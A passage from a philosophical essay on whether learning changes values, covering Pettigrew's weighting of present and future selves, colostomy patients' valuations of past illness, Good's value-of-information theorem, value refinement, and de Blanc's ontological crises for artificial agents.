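Pettigrew accepts that people can learn a good deal about their future utilities from testimony and statistics. He concentrates on what to do when those utilities differ from present ones. In his own summary, he proposes that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The value of a life is then a weighted average of the utilities these selves assign to it.

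The main example in Pettigrew (2017), an earlier draft of the book, is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The police would give her very little room for self-direction, which she values almost as much as conformity. Her present utility for police work is 3, and for conservation work it is 5. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police she will come to value conformity more, and her later utility for police work will be 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change and it will still be worth 5 to her. Pettigrew first gives her past selves no weight. If her present self has weight *α* and her future self has the rest, the two careers score as follows:

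Police: 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*) = 10 − 7*α*

Conservation: 5*α* + 5(1 − *α*) = 5

The scores are equal when *α* is 5/7.

| Weight on present self | Police | Conservation | Aneri should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 5 | Conservation |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Police |

Past selves can also change the result. If Aneri's past self had the same utilities as her present one, and all three selves count equally, police work wins by 5.33 to 5. Suppose instead that as a teenager she loved her freedom and would have given police work a utility of 0 and conservation 6. With equal weights, conservation then wins by 5.33 to 4.33.

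The calculation can also use statistics about other recruits. If police work has only a probability *p* of changing her values, and its value to her otherwise stays at 3, its score (again ignoring the past) is 3 + 7*p*(1 − *α*). With equal weight on the present and the future, she should join only if *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

The result depends on the figure of 10 as much as on the weights. In Pettigrew's story, police work would suit the later Aneri only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her now, which sounds more like 5.5 than 10. With 5.5, she should join the police only if her present self has a weight below 0.2.

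It is also hard to say what would make either figure correct. Multiplying all the numbers in a person's utility function by a positive constant leaves it representing the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The later police officer gives police work 10 and conservation 1. Halving both numbers would represent her preferences just as well, but police work could then never score above 5, whatever the weights. Pettigrew therefore needs a common scale for different selves, and he argues that it is possible to construct one. Paul doubts this. She also objects that he treats a person's future selves like third parties, when the difficulty was how that person could regard them as herself.

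Even with a common scale, we need some way to decide how much weight the present and future selves get. Giving all the weight to the present self leads to strange purchases. A post on the Oxford University Press blog describes someone who loves Disney World and could buy a year's pass that becomes valid when he is 80. Judged by his present values alone, the pass is worth a high price, although he expects to have little use for it at that age. Giving all the weight to the future self is no better. Pettigrew's character Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, knowing that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. If only his retired self counted, he would have no reason to make the commitment, however much the charities matter to him now.

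If we weight each self by how long it lasts, Aneri's police values would easily outweigh her present ones, since they may last thirty years and her present values only one more. The same weighting would favour any early, lasting change that she would find agreeable afterwards, even if she found the prospect horrible beforehand.

Parfit defended caring less about a future self who is less closely connected to the present one, a view that Pettigrew discusses at length. This would keep Aneri's present self from being outweighed by a later self who is like a stranger to her. But it would also give less weight to a later self who had changed by becoming wiser, unless the theorist could say which changes were improvements. Aneri could instead decide for herself how much each self should count. That may be the most natural answer, but it lets her present self settle the matter, since the later police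 officer might have chosen different weights.

### Whose approval counts

In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. His old self had wanted to avoid acquiring the preferences that his new self approved of having. On whether he chose rightly, she writes, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

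The man's new preferences may be adaptive, meaning that he formed them to fit the life he ended up with. Adaptive preferences can be good for the person who has them. As a father, he would be worse off if he spent every evening wishing he were at a party. But their later value to him doesn't make them a good reason to become a father. If he would have become equally attached to almost any life, his later contentment is very weak evidence about which one to choose. And if he objects to becoming a certain sort of person, the fact that this person won't mind hardly answers his objection.

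Pettigrew's example of Deborah illustrates the point more forcefully. If she conceives now, while she has a virus, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having it to having any other. Nobody would criticise that preference in a mother, but it gives her no good reason to conceive now. Her case isn't purely about her own good, because the child is the one who would get cancer.

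The same difficulty affects nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steers approve of the result. As Pettigrew explains, Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that a nudge towards a transformative experience could pass this test merely because it changed the values of the people judging it.

Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, treats the later self's values as decisive. He holds that life goes well for a person at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of match what she values at that time. This defines her good without reference to an informed self. An informed adviser can still help her, but needs this or another account of well-being before giving any advice.

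Shogenji writes W(x | y) for a person's well-being in life x as judged by the values she would have in life y. His example is a choice between becoming a modestly successful musician and living in idle comfort. Suppose the musician would come to love her work and the idler would grow bored. The idler might still prefer idleness because she has come to hate practising, which would make W(musician | idler) low. Shogenji sets this judgement aside because it is made from outside the musician's life. He instead compares W(musician | musician) with W(idler | idler), and on that comparison the musician's life is better.

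He then defines regret by the same comparison. A person regrets a choice if an alternative life would have been better, by the values she would have had in it, than her actual life is by the values she has now. Her values are defective if she will regret getting what they recommend, so a theory based entirely on her own attitudes can still criticise them. If she would regret neither of two lives, she may choose either. Often she would regret neither because the two are good in such different ways that neither is better.

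The comparison still uses one figure from the musician and another from the idler. Shogenji objects that Pettigrew's common scale relies on comparisons across different sets of values, but Shogenji's own definition of regret seems to need them too. He can avoid the problem in clear cases, where one life satisfies the person and the other disappoints her by its own standards. When both lives satisfy her, he often has to say there is no answer. That is believable when the two lives are a musician's and a philosopher's, and it means Nadia may get no guidance if she would be content either way.

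Cheragh's novel is a harder test. Suppose that if she writes it, her life will be worth 3 by her new, higher standards. If she doesn't, she will wish she had, but she will keep her old standards, and her life will be worth 4 by those. By Shogenji's comparison, she should not write it. But her new standards might come from having learned a great deal about novels, so that she sees the faults in hers more accurately. Her improved judgement would then count against writing the novel simply because it makes her harder to please.

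Shogenji wouldn't accept this as a refutation, because he gives intuitions about cases no role in assessing theories of well-being. He also sees adaptation as useful, and suggests that people facing great uncertainty might keep their values malleable so that they can be satisfied with whatever they get. But his guidance is explicitly for someone who values her future well-being, and in working it out he assumes that she cares about nothing else. The man who feared becoming boring cared about being happy later, but he also cared about what he would be happy with.

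His case would have been easier if he had wanted to change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, is serious about everything and would like to be slightly less serious. He expects to become more like his friend Gail if he spends more time with her. His present self wants the new preferences and his later self will presumably be glad to have them, so the weights given to each self don't affect the decision. Nadia could similarly want to become someone who puts a child first. She still couldn't imagine the result of the change beforehand, but if she later approved of it, her approval wouldn't rest only on values that motherhood had given her.

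## People who have lived both lives: patients who judge a past illness

A parent can't become childless again to compare the two lives, but some patients do return to their earlier condition. In a colostomy, a surgeon redirects the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, and waste passes into a bag that the patient empties several times a day. Some colostomies are permanent, while others are temporary and a second operation restores normal bowel function. A patient who has had both operations knows what it's like to live with a colostomy and without one, so she seems to be the sort of judge Mill had in mind. She also resembles the informed self at the end of the amnesia model, because she is judging a life she remembers but no longer lives.

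Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, compared people whose colostomies had been reversed with current colostomy patients and the public. They surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had had the reversal, and 567 members of the public over the internet. The public were given only a short description of life with a colostomy, which Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2007) reprint in *Sensitivity to disgust, stigma, and adjustment to life with a colostomy*, a second paper from the same survey. The description mentions the bag, occasional smells, noises and leaks, and a ban on lifting very heavy weights, and adds that daily life is otherwise not greatly affected.

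### Trading years for health

The main measure was the time trade-off, which asks how much life someone would give up to be rid of a condition. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe the version they used with colostomy patients. The patients imagined that they had ten years (120 months) to live and said how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months. The utility of life with a colostomy is then the share of the time that is left:

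(120 − 18) / 120 = 0.85

Someone who would give up four years gives it a utility of 72/120, or 0.6, while someone who wouldn't give up a day gives it 1, the same as normal health.

Smith and colleagues found that former patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower utility than current patients did. Although the former patients had lived that life, their answers were similar to those of members of the public who had read a few sentences about it. This similarity bears on Sobel's argument against the report model, which he rejected because he thought that only people who have experienced certain lives can evaluate them.

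The difference matters for public spending. A treatment that spares someone ten years with a colostomy gains the equivalent of 1.5 healthy years if life with a colostomy has a utility of 0.85, and 4 healthy years if it has a utility of 0.6. Loewenstein and Ubel noted in 2008 that Britain's decisions about paying for new drugs relied on trade-offs made by the general public.

The groups do agree about which life is better. The typical current patient would also rather have normal bowel function, and would give up a year and a half of life for it. People who have lived with two surgical arrangements can also agree about which is better. *Long-Term Followup of Patients with Active J-Reservoirs after Restorative Proctocolectomy* covers patients who had lived with an ileostomy, a similar operation on the small intestine, and then with an internal reservoir that does away with the bag. Of these,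 86.4 per cent said life with the reservoir was better and 9.4 per cent said it was worse. They all had the reservoir when they answered, though, and people who had switched from a reservoir to an ileostomy might well disagree. Mill's test seems to work reasonably well for deciding which of these lives is better. But the colostomy patients disagree about how much better, and a person needs to know that before she risks an operation or gives up a year of her life.

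### Faulty memories

Smith and colleagues question the accuracy of the former patients' memories. These patients may have relied on a theory about how they had lived instead of recalling it. Since a colostomy is plainly worse than normal health, they may have inferred that they had been much less happy with one.

*After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012) found an error of this kind in new colostomy patients, who rated their well-being in the week after they left hospital. A month later they rated it again and recalled how they had been at first. Their ratings had risen by about 4 points, but they remembered a rise of about 9 (effect sizes of 0.27 and 0.48), because they now thought they had started out worse than they had said at the time. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* reports something similar for 44 people with spinal cord injuries. Their average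 rating of their own health fell by 0.02 between two interviews, but afterwards they recalled a rise of 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant.

Other patients remember some things badly and others well. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled seven of ten aspects of their earlier lives as worse than they had reported. They had rated their ability to carry out their usual roles at 72 out of 100 on average, and later remembered it as 41. But they recalled their overall quality of life about correctly. The hip and knee patients in *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)* were also about right, remembering their health before surgery as only slightly worse than they had reported. Dialysis patients in *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* remembered their recent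 moods quite accurately, while the healthy comparison group remembered theirs as worse than they had been.

We can't tell whether the former colostomy patients had forgotten what life with a colostomy was like. Each person was surveyed only once, and nobody had asked the former patients to value that life while they were living it, so their later answers can't be compared with earlier ones.

### Changed standards

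Even a rating that a patient gave while ill might not show whether she later misremembers the illness. Suppose she rates her life at 70 while she has a colostomy, and after the reversal says it was about 50. She may have forgotten how well she was coping, or she may remember it perfectly but, now that she is healthy, expect more of a life before rating it 70.

A response shift is a change in what someone's answers mean. *A pre-illness reference reminder alters cross-sectional patient-reported outcome responses* (2026) lists three ways it can happen. In recalibration, a person's internal standard moves, so she rates the same state differently. In reprioritisation, some parts of life come to matter more to her and others less. In reconceptualisation, she changes her idea of what health is. As the title indicates, merely reminding patients of their lives before they fell ill changed their ratings.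 Former colostomy patients are back in normal health, so they have little need of such a reminder.

In the "thentest", a common test for response shift, people rate their earlier state again and researchers compare the new rating with the original. Peeters and colleagues did almost exactly this to detect errors of memory, and they admit that their data can't rule out a change of scale. Patients' comments on their answers can help distinguish the two. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of interview studies, describes one study in which 14 of 65 patients gave evidence of a shift. Eleven said that some of their later answers gave a more favourable picture of their early symptoms than their first answers had, and six said that some gave a less favourable one (three patients said both). People's standards evidently don't all move in the same direction.

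Loewenstein and Ubel describe a test of recalibration, the possibility that illness leads patients to give higher ratings in general. They and their colleagues asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. The patients rated these circumstances no higher than the healthy people did, but they still rated their own condition higher than healthy people rated it.

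*Assessment of quality of life in cancer patients using anchoring vignettes* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Cancer patients read about a person with mainly physical problems and rated that person's health higher than the general public did. The study takes this as a sign that the patients' frame of reference had changed. But the patients could also have learned that such problems are easier to live with than they look, in which case they would give a higher rating on an unchanged scale. Dandruff and commuting make a better test because people learn little about either from having cancer, diabetes or emphysema.

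The time trade-off should be less open to recalibration than a rating out of 100, because a year is the same length for everyone. But a change in priorities can still affect the answers. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set*, which followed fracture patients for 18 months and used time trade-off questions, concludes that response shift may substantially affect how people value states of health. A patient who has come to care less about swimming and more about her grandchildren will give up less time to get rid of the bag. She is still measuring in the same years, but her evaluative perspective has changed.

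Patients don't always rate their condition better than outsiders do. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people in pain gave pain a lower utility than people without pain did. This makes it less likely that patients are just putting a brave face on whatever condition they have.

### The same operation, a different life

The former patients may also be right about their own past. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 people for six months after a colostomy or ileostomy, 41 of whom expected that surgeons could reverse it. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale among those with a permanent one, but fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among those with a reversible one, although symptoms were no worse. Whether an operation is reversible depends mostly on anatomy, so the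 groups probably didn't differ much in temperament at the start. One explanation is that people don't try to get used to something they expect to be rid of.

Only 33 people gave usable answers at both the start and the end, so the result isn't certain. If it holds, though, it changes how the 2006 survey should be read. All the former patients in that survey had colostomies that turned out to be reversible, and many had presumably spent their time with one waiting for it to end. They could remember that time perfectly and still know little about the settled life of someone who has had a colostomy for ten years. Sobel's informed self has to live each life as the actual person would, which would include believing that the colostomy was permanent.

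The groups also differed in their illnesses. Among current patients, 41 of 95 gave cancer as the reason for their operation, compared with 11 of 100 former patients, who more often had inflammatory bowel disease. This could distort the time trade-off, because someone who has had cancer may be reluctant to give up any time at all, which would raise the utility of whatever condition she was asked about.

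### Happiness and what else people want

Psychologists and philosophers usually use the term "adaptation" for the process by which patients come to terms with illness. *Adaptation and illness severity* (2023), a philosophical article that draws on research into adaptation, describes it as changing oneself while one's circumstances stay the same, and reports that healthy people tend to underestimate it. Adaptation need not involve a response shift. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* (2023) explains that a patient's efforts to cope can improve her life without changing what she means by her answers.

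If healthy people's only mistake were to underestimate adaptation, correcting it should bring their valuations closer to the patients'. Loewenstein and Ubel report an attempt to correct it by having people think about good and bad events in their own pasts and whether their feelings about them had faded faster than expected. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But the same exercise had no significant effect on time trade-off answers for any of four conditions, including a colostomy. People came to accept that they would be fairly happy with the condition, but they were still willing to give up about as much life to avoid it.

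This is the best evidence that the disagreement isn't only about facts, though it's indirect because it comes from people imagining an illness and not from former patients. It also fits the current patients' answers. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, these patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies, but they would still give up 15 per cent of their remaining lives to be rid of their colostomies. They evidently want something besides a good mood, perhaps control over their own bodies or the freedom to do things they may never do.

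Living with a colostomy might also change how disgusting a person finds it, so that a former patient remembers emptying the bag with a revulsion she didn't feel at the time. The survey gives this idea only weak support. On a seven-point measure of disgust at bowel functions, current patients averaged 4.57 and the public 5.09. The average for all 195 patients was 4.65, which implies about 4.7 for former patients. Former patients were therefore much closer to current patients than to the public in disgust, but close to the public in how they valued life with a colostomy. Disgust probably doesn't explain most of the gap, although a two-question measure could miss a good deal.

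Suppose that a patient, Ruth, would have given up one year of ten to live without her colostomy when she had it, and would give up four to avoid one now that she doesn't. She then reads in her old diary that she was cheerful most days. Ruth may decide that she had forgotten this, and lower her answer to one. Or she may keep her answer at four, saying that she always knew she had been cheerful, but that she had merely stopped minding a loss that was worth minding. Her earlier self could reply that she had found out how little the loss mattered. Ruth can't determine which of them to believe from the diary or from a larger survey.

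Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither happiness nor choice is enough to measure welfare alone, and that public policy needs a mixture of both that varies with the context. That is sensible advice for a health service, which has to set a figure and can revise it later, but it is less helpful to a full-information theory. An informed Ruth would have a perfect memory and know exactly what she had meant by a 70, so two of the explanations for the gap wouldn't apply to her. She would still have to decide how much normal bowel function is worth to someone who can be happy without it, and none of the people in these surveys could make that decision from both perspectives at once.

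### Views that change with parenthood

A change in values is easier to detect when researchers question the same people before and after, because nobody has to remember what she used to think. *A longitudinal dyadic analysis of gender ideology during the transition into parenthood* uses data from British couples surveyed between 1991 and 2020. Its fixed-effects model compares each couple with itself over time, so lasting differences between parents and non-parents can't produce the result. Wives' views of gender roles became more traditional as they became mothers. *Value change in men and women entering parenthood*, a 2018 paper in the citation index Exaly, found that new mothers' priorities shift towards conservation values, psychologists' term for security, conformity and tradition.

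These are shifts in group averages, and many mothers' views may hardly change. The shifts are also much smaller than the wholesale change that worries prospective parents in Paul's argument. But they concern what people think a good family life looks like, which is something a prospective mother might ask other mothers about.

The British study also found that wives' views changed most when their husbands held more traditional views and earned more than they did. This suggests that the mothers were not only finding out what it is like to have a child. Some may have learned that one parent at home suits a family in which the other earns most of the money. Others may have come to approve of an arrangement because they were already living in it. If a mother tells Nadia that she is glad she gave up work, Nadia might ask what she thought about it before the baby was born.

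## When learning leaves values intact: the expected-utility agent

Nadia can't easily tell whether the mothers she asks have learned something or now care about different things. Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that learning changes an agent's probabilities but not her utilities. For such an agent, they can prove that free information never lowers expected utility.

Philosophers usually credit the proof to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson published it in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey knew of the result but never published it.

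### A free forecast

Ines, an invented farmer, has to choose a crop for her only field. She thinks a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely. Barley (act A) is worth 10 to her in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, while sorghum (act B) is worth 4 in either. If she chooses blind, she plants barley, which has an expected utility of 5. If a perfectly reliable forecast first tells her which summer is coming, she plants barley before a wet one and sorghum before a dry one, and can expect 7:

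Blind: max(½ × 10 + ½ × 0, ½ × 4 + ½ × 4) = 5

Informed: ½ × max(10, 4) + ½ × max(0, 4) = 7

The forecast is therefore worth 2 to her. Schwarz explains the general proof in the same terms in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Someone who chooses without the information gets the maximum of some averages, while someone who chooses with it gets the average of some maxima, which can never be lower. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to letting each American state have the tax regime that gives its residents the highest income. Total national income is then at least as high as under any single national regime.

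The theorem concerns what a person should expect, and true information can still mislead her. In an example from Pettigrew's essay, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she plans to stay in. Then she learns that it isn't raining, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10. She goes out, finds that it's windy, and gets 6 instead of 8. She was still right to want to know whether it was raining, because the expected utility of finding out was ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8, or about 9.3, compared with 8 for staying in without knowing.

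### What the theorem requires

The information must be free and take no time to get. The agent must also update in the standard Bayesian way. After Ines hears a forecast, for example, her probability for a wet summer must be the one she had already given it on the supposition of that forecast. She must then choose an act with the highest expected utility. Finally, exactly one of the things she might learn must be true whatever the world is like, and she must learn that one.

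Ahmed and Salow show what can happen when the possible bodies of evidence do overlap. A clock has no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. With a glance, a viewer can only narrow the hand's position to the true one and its two neighbors. She can bet that the position is an odd number, that it is even, or both. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she should refuse both, since each has an even chance of winning. But if the hand is at 53, a glance narrows the possibilities to 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. She loses in the same way wherever the hand points. The example depends on the disputed claim that she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. If she could, she would know that the hand was at the middle position of the three.

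The information also mustn't spoil the options. Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. If she reads a plot summary before choosing, she will want the biography, so she is better off not knowing. Sobel's example of first kisses is similar. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggests treating reading a novel when you know the ending as a different act from reading it when you don't. That seems reasonable, but then learning the ending removes an option, and the theorem assumes that the options stay the same.

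In both cases the person wants the same thing throughout. The bettor wants money and the reader wants suspense. The theorem depends on this constancy because it uses the same utilities to predict the informed agent's choice and to evaluate it. Schwarz makes the assumption explicit in his reconstruction of the proof, where he stipulates that the agent's basic desires don't change.

### When the forecast changes the farmer

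Suppose the only forecast comes from a naturalist who runs a weather station, and Ines must spend a week with her to get it. Ines knows that a week of moths and orchids would make her want to give the field over to wildflowers (act C). Her present utility for wildflowers is 1 in either summer.

| | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: barley | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: sorghum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
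| C: wildflowers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ines would come home knowing exactly what the weather would be and plant wildflowers anyway. By her present utilities, she would get 1 instead of the 5 she could have had by staying at home, so the information that was worth 2 is now worth −4.

If wildflowers are worth 12 to her after the visit and she values the two crops as before, she will then think the visit gained her 7, because otherwise she would have planted barley. Pettigrew's weights for present and future selves could combine −4 and 7 into a single figure, but Good's theorem includes no such weights.

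Ines may not be sure that the naturalist will win her over. If the probability is *p*, the visit is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 1*p* − 5 = 2 − 6*p* by her present utilities, so she should go only if *p* is below one third. A one-in-three risk of a change in values is enough to cancel the benefit of a perfect forecast.

She could also send her neighbour, with instructions to plant barley if the naturalist forecasts a wet summer and sorghum if the forecast is dry. Ines would then get her 7 without learning anything herself. This fits what Ahmed and Salow would advise instead of "look before you leap", which is to make what you do depend on the answer to a question. They think that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. Sending the neighbour works for Ines but not for a full-information theory, because the theory depends on what she would want once she was informed, and her instructions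 only apply what she wants already.

Economists have studied a related reason for avoiding free information. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, consider someone whose preferences are inconsistent over time and who consumes something that affects her future welfare. She may stop learning about the effect before she knows how large it is, because she can't commit to her later choices. A smoker, for example, might prefer not to learn that smoking is less dangerous than she fears, because she would then smoke more than she now wants to. Her preferences conflict whether or not she learns anything, whereas in Ines's case the learning creates the conflict.

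### Possibilities nobody had considered

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent already has a utility for every act in every state. But people often learn of possibilities they had never thought about, which decision theorists call growth in awareness. Suppose a monastery asks Ines whether a hermit could live in her field. She had never thought of this, even as an unlikely possibility, and she has no utility for it.

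Under reverse Bayesianism, a well-known proposal for how her probabilities should change in such cases, a new possibility takes some probability from the old ones but leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If Ines learns about a third kind of summer, with frost in June, and gives it a probability of one fifth, the wet and dry summers, which had a half each, get two fifths each. No similar rule determines how much a hermit is worth. She may be able to work it out from things she already cares about, such as the rent or having somebody near the sheep at night. If none of her existing concerns bears on hermits, she will have to form a new one.

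An informed self would constantly have to work out new utilities, since most of the lives open to a person contain things she has never considered. So it matters whether in doing this she finds out what she already values or comes to value something else.

### The arborist and the baker

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, try to extend Good's result to the first of these. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found in the wild. They can fight over it or divide it, and any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. After thinking more carefully or talking, they realise that "divide the orange" covers several arrangements. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, for pastries. If each cared only about that part, an equal split would give each of them half of what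 they wanted, while giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind would give each of them all of it.

London and Mohseni call this value refinement. The agent takes an act that she has considered only in outline and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. She doesn't know in advance what she will think of them, but they require her expectations to satisfy the refinement reflection principle:

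U₀(A) = E[*q* × *u*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *u*₂]

Here U₀(A) is the utility she gives the act now, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the utilities she will give the two versions after thinking about them, *q* is the probability she will then give to the first version if she does A, and E is her present expectation. Under this principle, she can't expect reflection to make the act look better or worse on average. If she did, she should already have changed her mind about the act.

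Suppose Ines values planting barley at 5 and has never distinguished barley for brewing from barley for animal feed. She thinks there is an even chance that, when she looks into the difference, one will be worth 8 to her and the other 2. Otherwise both will be worth 5. With *q* at one half, the average is 5 either way, so the principle holds. But she doesn't have to settle for the average, because if the two differ she can plant the better one. She can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 5, or 6.5, so looking into the difference is worth 1.5 to her.

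The theorem generalizes this. If an agent refines her best act into two versions, her expectations satisfy the reflection principle, and she thinks the versions might differ in value, then her best option after refinement has a strictly higher expected utility than her best option before. The proof needs only the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that gives some weight to each. When refinement takes effort, she should continue as long as the gain from the next step is at least as large as the disutility of the effort. If successive steps would gain Ines 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and the effort of each has a disutility of 0.5, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 1.1.

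London and Mohseni also show that refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values without anyone weighing them against each other. Greta might have to choose between being frank and being kind at dinner. If she notices that she could speak to her friend alone the next morning, she may find this both franker and kinder than anything she could have said at the table. They show only that she has some chance of finding such an option, unless she is already certain that there isn't one.

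It's not obvious how much anybody in the orange story learns about his values. The arborist presumably knew that he wanted seeds but had overlooked a way to divide the orange that gave him all of them. Discovering this is more like learning when the film starts than learning what a life in the convent is like.

### Refinement without reflection

London and Mohseni say that their results don't cover transformative experiences. In the changes they model, the agent specifies more precisely the commitments she already endorses. The restriction is reasonable, but none of the theorem's conditions enforces it.

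Suppose Ines would value brewing barley and feed barley equally, at 5 each, if she thought about it calmly. Instead she visits a hypnotist, who tosses a coin to decide which kind to make her love (8) and which to make her dislike (2). Before the visit, her expected utility for each kind is still 5, so the reflection principle holds, and she is certain that the two utilities will end up different. The theorem therefore implies that the utility of her best option will rise from 5 to 8. But by the values she would have reached on her own, she gains nothing, because both kinds are still worth 5.

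This happens because the theorem evaluates her options after refinement using the utilities she has at that point. Good's agent already has a full set of utilities, so his theorem can use them to evaluate her later choice. London and Mohseni's agent has no present utilities for the two kinds of barley, so the proof has to use her later ones, and it can't show that she was already committed to them.

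Ines's week with the naturalist violates the reflection principle, because she now gives wildflowers a utility of 1 but expects to give them 12 when she gets back. This makes the principle a useful test for somebody invited to a recruiter's weekend retreat. If she can predict that she will come home more enthusiastic, and the prediction doesn't make her more enthusiastic now, she isn't expecting merely to discover what she wants. The test misses the hypnotist because nobody can predict which way he will shift a person's values.

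It is harder to tell afterwards whether learning left a person's values intact or changed them. A feeling of recognition doesn't help much, because an arborist who says he always wanted the seeds sounds much like a convert who says she was always looking for God. People's memories of their earlier attitudes aren't reliable enough to show which of them is right.

Asking the earlier self would be better. If someone had asked the arborist a day earlier whether he preferred the seeds or the rind, he would presumably have said the seeds, so he had the preference before anyone drew the distinction. But this works because he can understand the question in a few seconds. The sociable woman considering the convent might have to live there for years before she understood the question as a nun does, and by then she would no longer be the earlier self.

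Comparing different orders of learning could also help show whether learning has changed someone's values. Suppose Ines will spend a week with the naturalist and a week with a brewer. If she would want wildflowers after one order and barley after the other, despite learning the same facts and making no mistakes, then at least one order has led her to value something she didn't value before. This is Railton's "big if" again. Ines can't make the comparison herself, because she goes through the two weeks in only one order.

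### Goals that depend on a mistaken model

Learning a plain fact can leave an agent unsure what it wants, even if its utility function is complete. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an artificial agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces this model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as basic objects, or at all.

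De Blanc works through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places, but its old utility function covers only four.

His solution is to translate each place in the new model into a place, or a mixture of places, in the old one, and to give it the utility the old model would have given. He looks for the translation that best lets each model predict both what happens in the other when the agent moves and what the agent sees there. A computer search matched the two ends of the new model to the two ends of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle place splits almost evenly between the old second and third.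 In the new model, the right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0. If the agent had instead valued the old second place at 6 and the third at 2, the new middle place would be worth about 4.

The old goal doesn't settle whether this is the right answer for the corridor, though it seems the natural one. In the four-place corridor, the right-hand end was also the place three steps from the left-hand end. In the longer corridor, three steps from the left leaves the agent one step short of the right-hand end. De Blanc mentions stopping there as a possible though less plausible answer. The agent never had to choose between the two descriptions. Under De Blanc's method, the choice depends on how well the two models fit together, and the reason anyone wanted the agent at the end of the corridor plays no part.

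An agent with goals only about its own perceptions would avoid the problem, since it receives the same kinds of signal whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about what happens in the world and use the signals only as a stand-in for it. For example, an agent that wanted only to *see* the right-hand end might be satisfied with a photograph of it.

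He adds that people go through such crises too. Suppose a woman has spent years protecting the newts in her pond, and a geneticist tells her that they belong to two species, one common and one very rare. She now has to decide whether she was protecting newts in general, the rare species or the life of the pond, even though she hasn't been converted to anything. Her past efforts were consistent with all three.

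### A buyer that forgets

A recent proposal has an AI system learn on a person's behalf, much as Ines's neighbour did, and then forget most of what it learned. The purpose is to solve a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until she has seen it, but by then she has no need to pay for it.

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market in which language models buy information. Each buyer has a question to answer and a budget. Sellers offer it passages from 725 research papers, and it reads the most promising ones in full before deciding which to buy. The system then erases the rejected passages from the buyer's memory, so the buyer answers using only what it bought. Buyers that could read passages before paying gave better answers than buyers that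 saw only details such as titles.

In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) point out that reading a passage may not be enough to judge it. In one of their examples, a buyer thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance. A seller's claim raises this to 40 per cent, but another fact the seller knows would lower it to 20. The claim looks more valuable without that fact, so the seller has a reason to leave it out.

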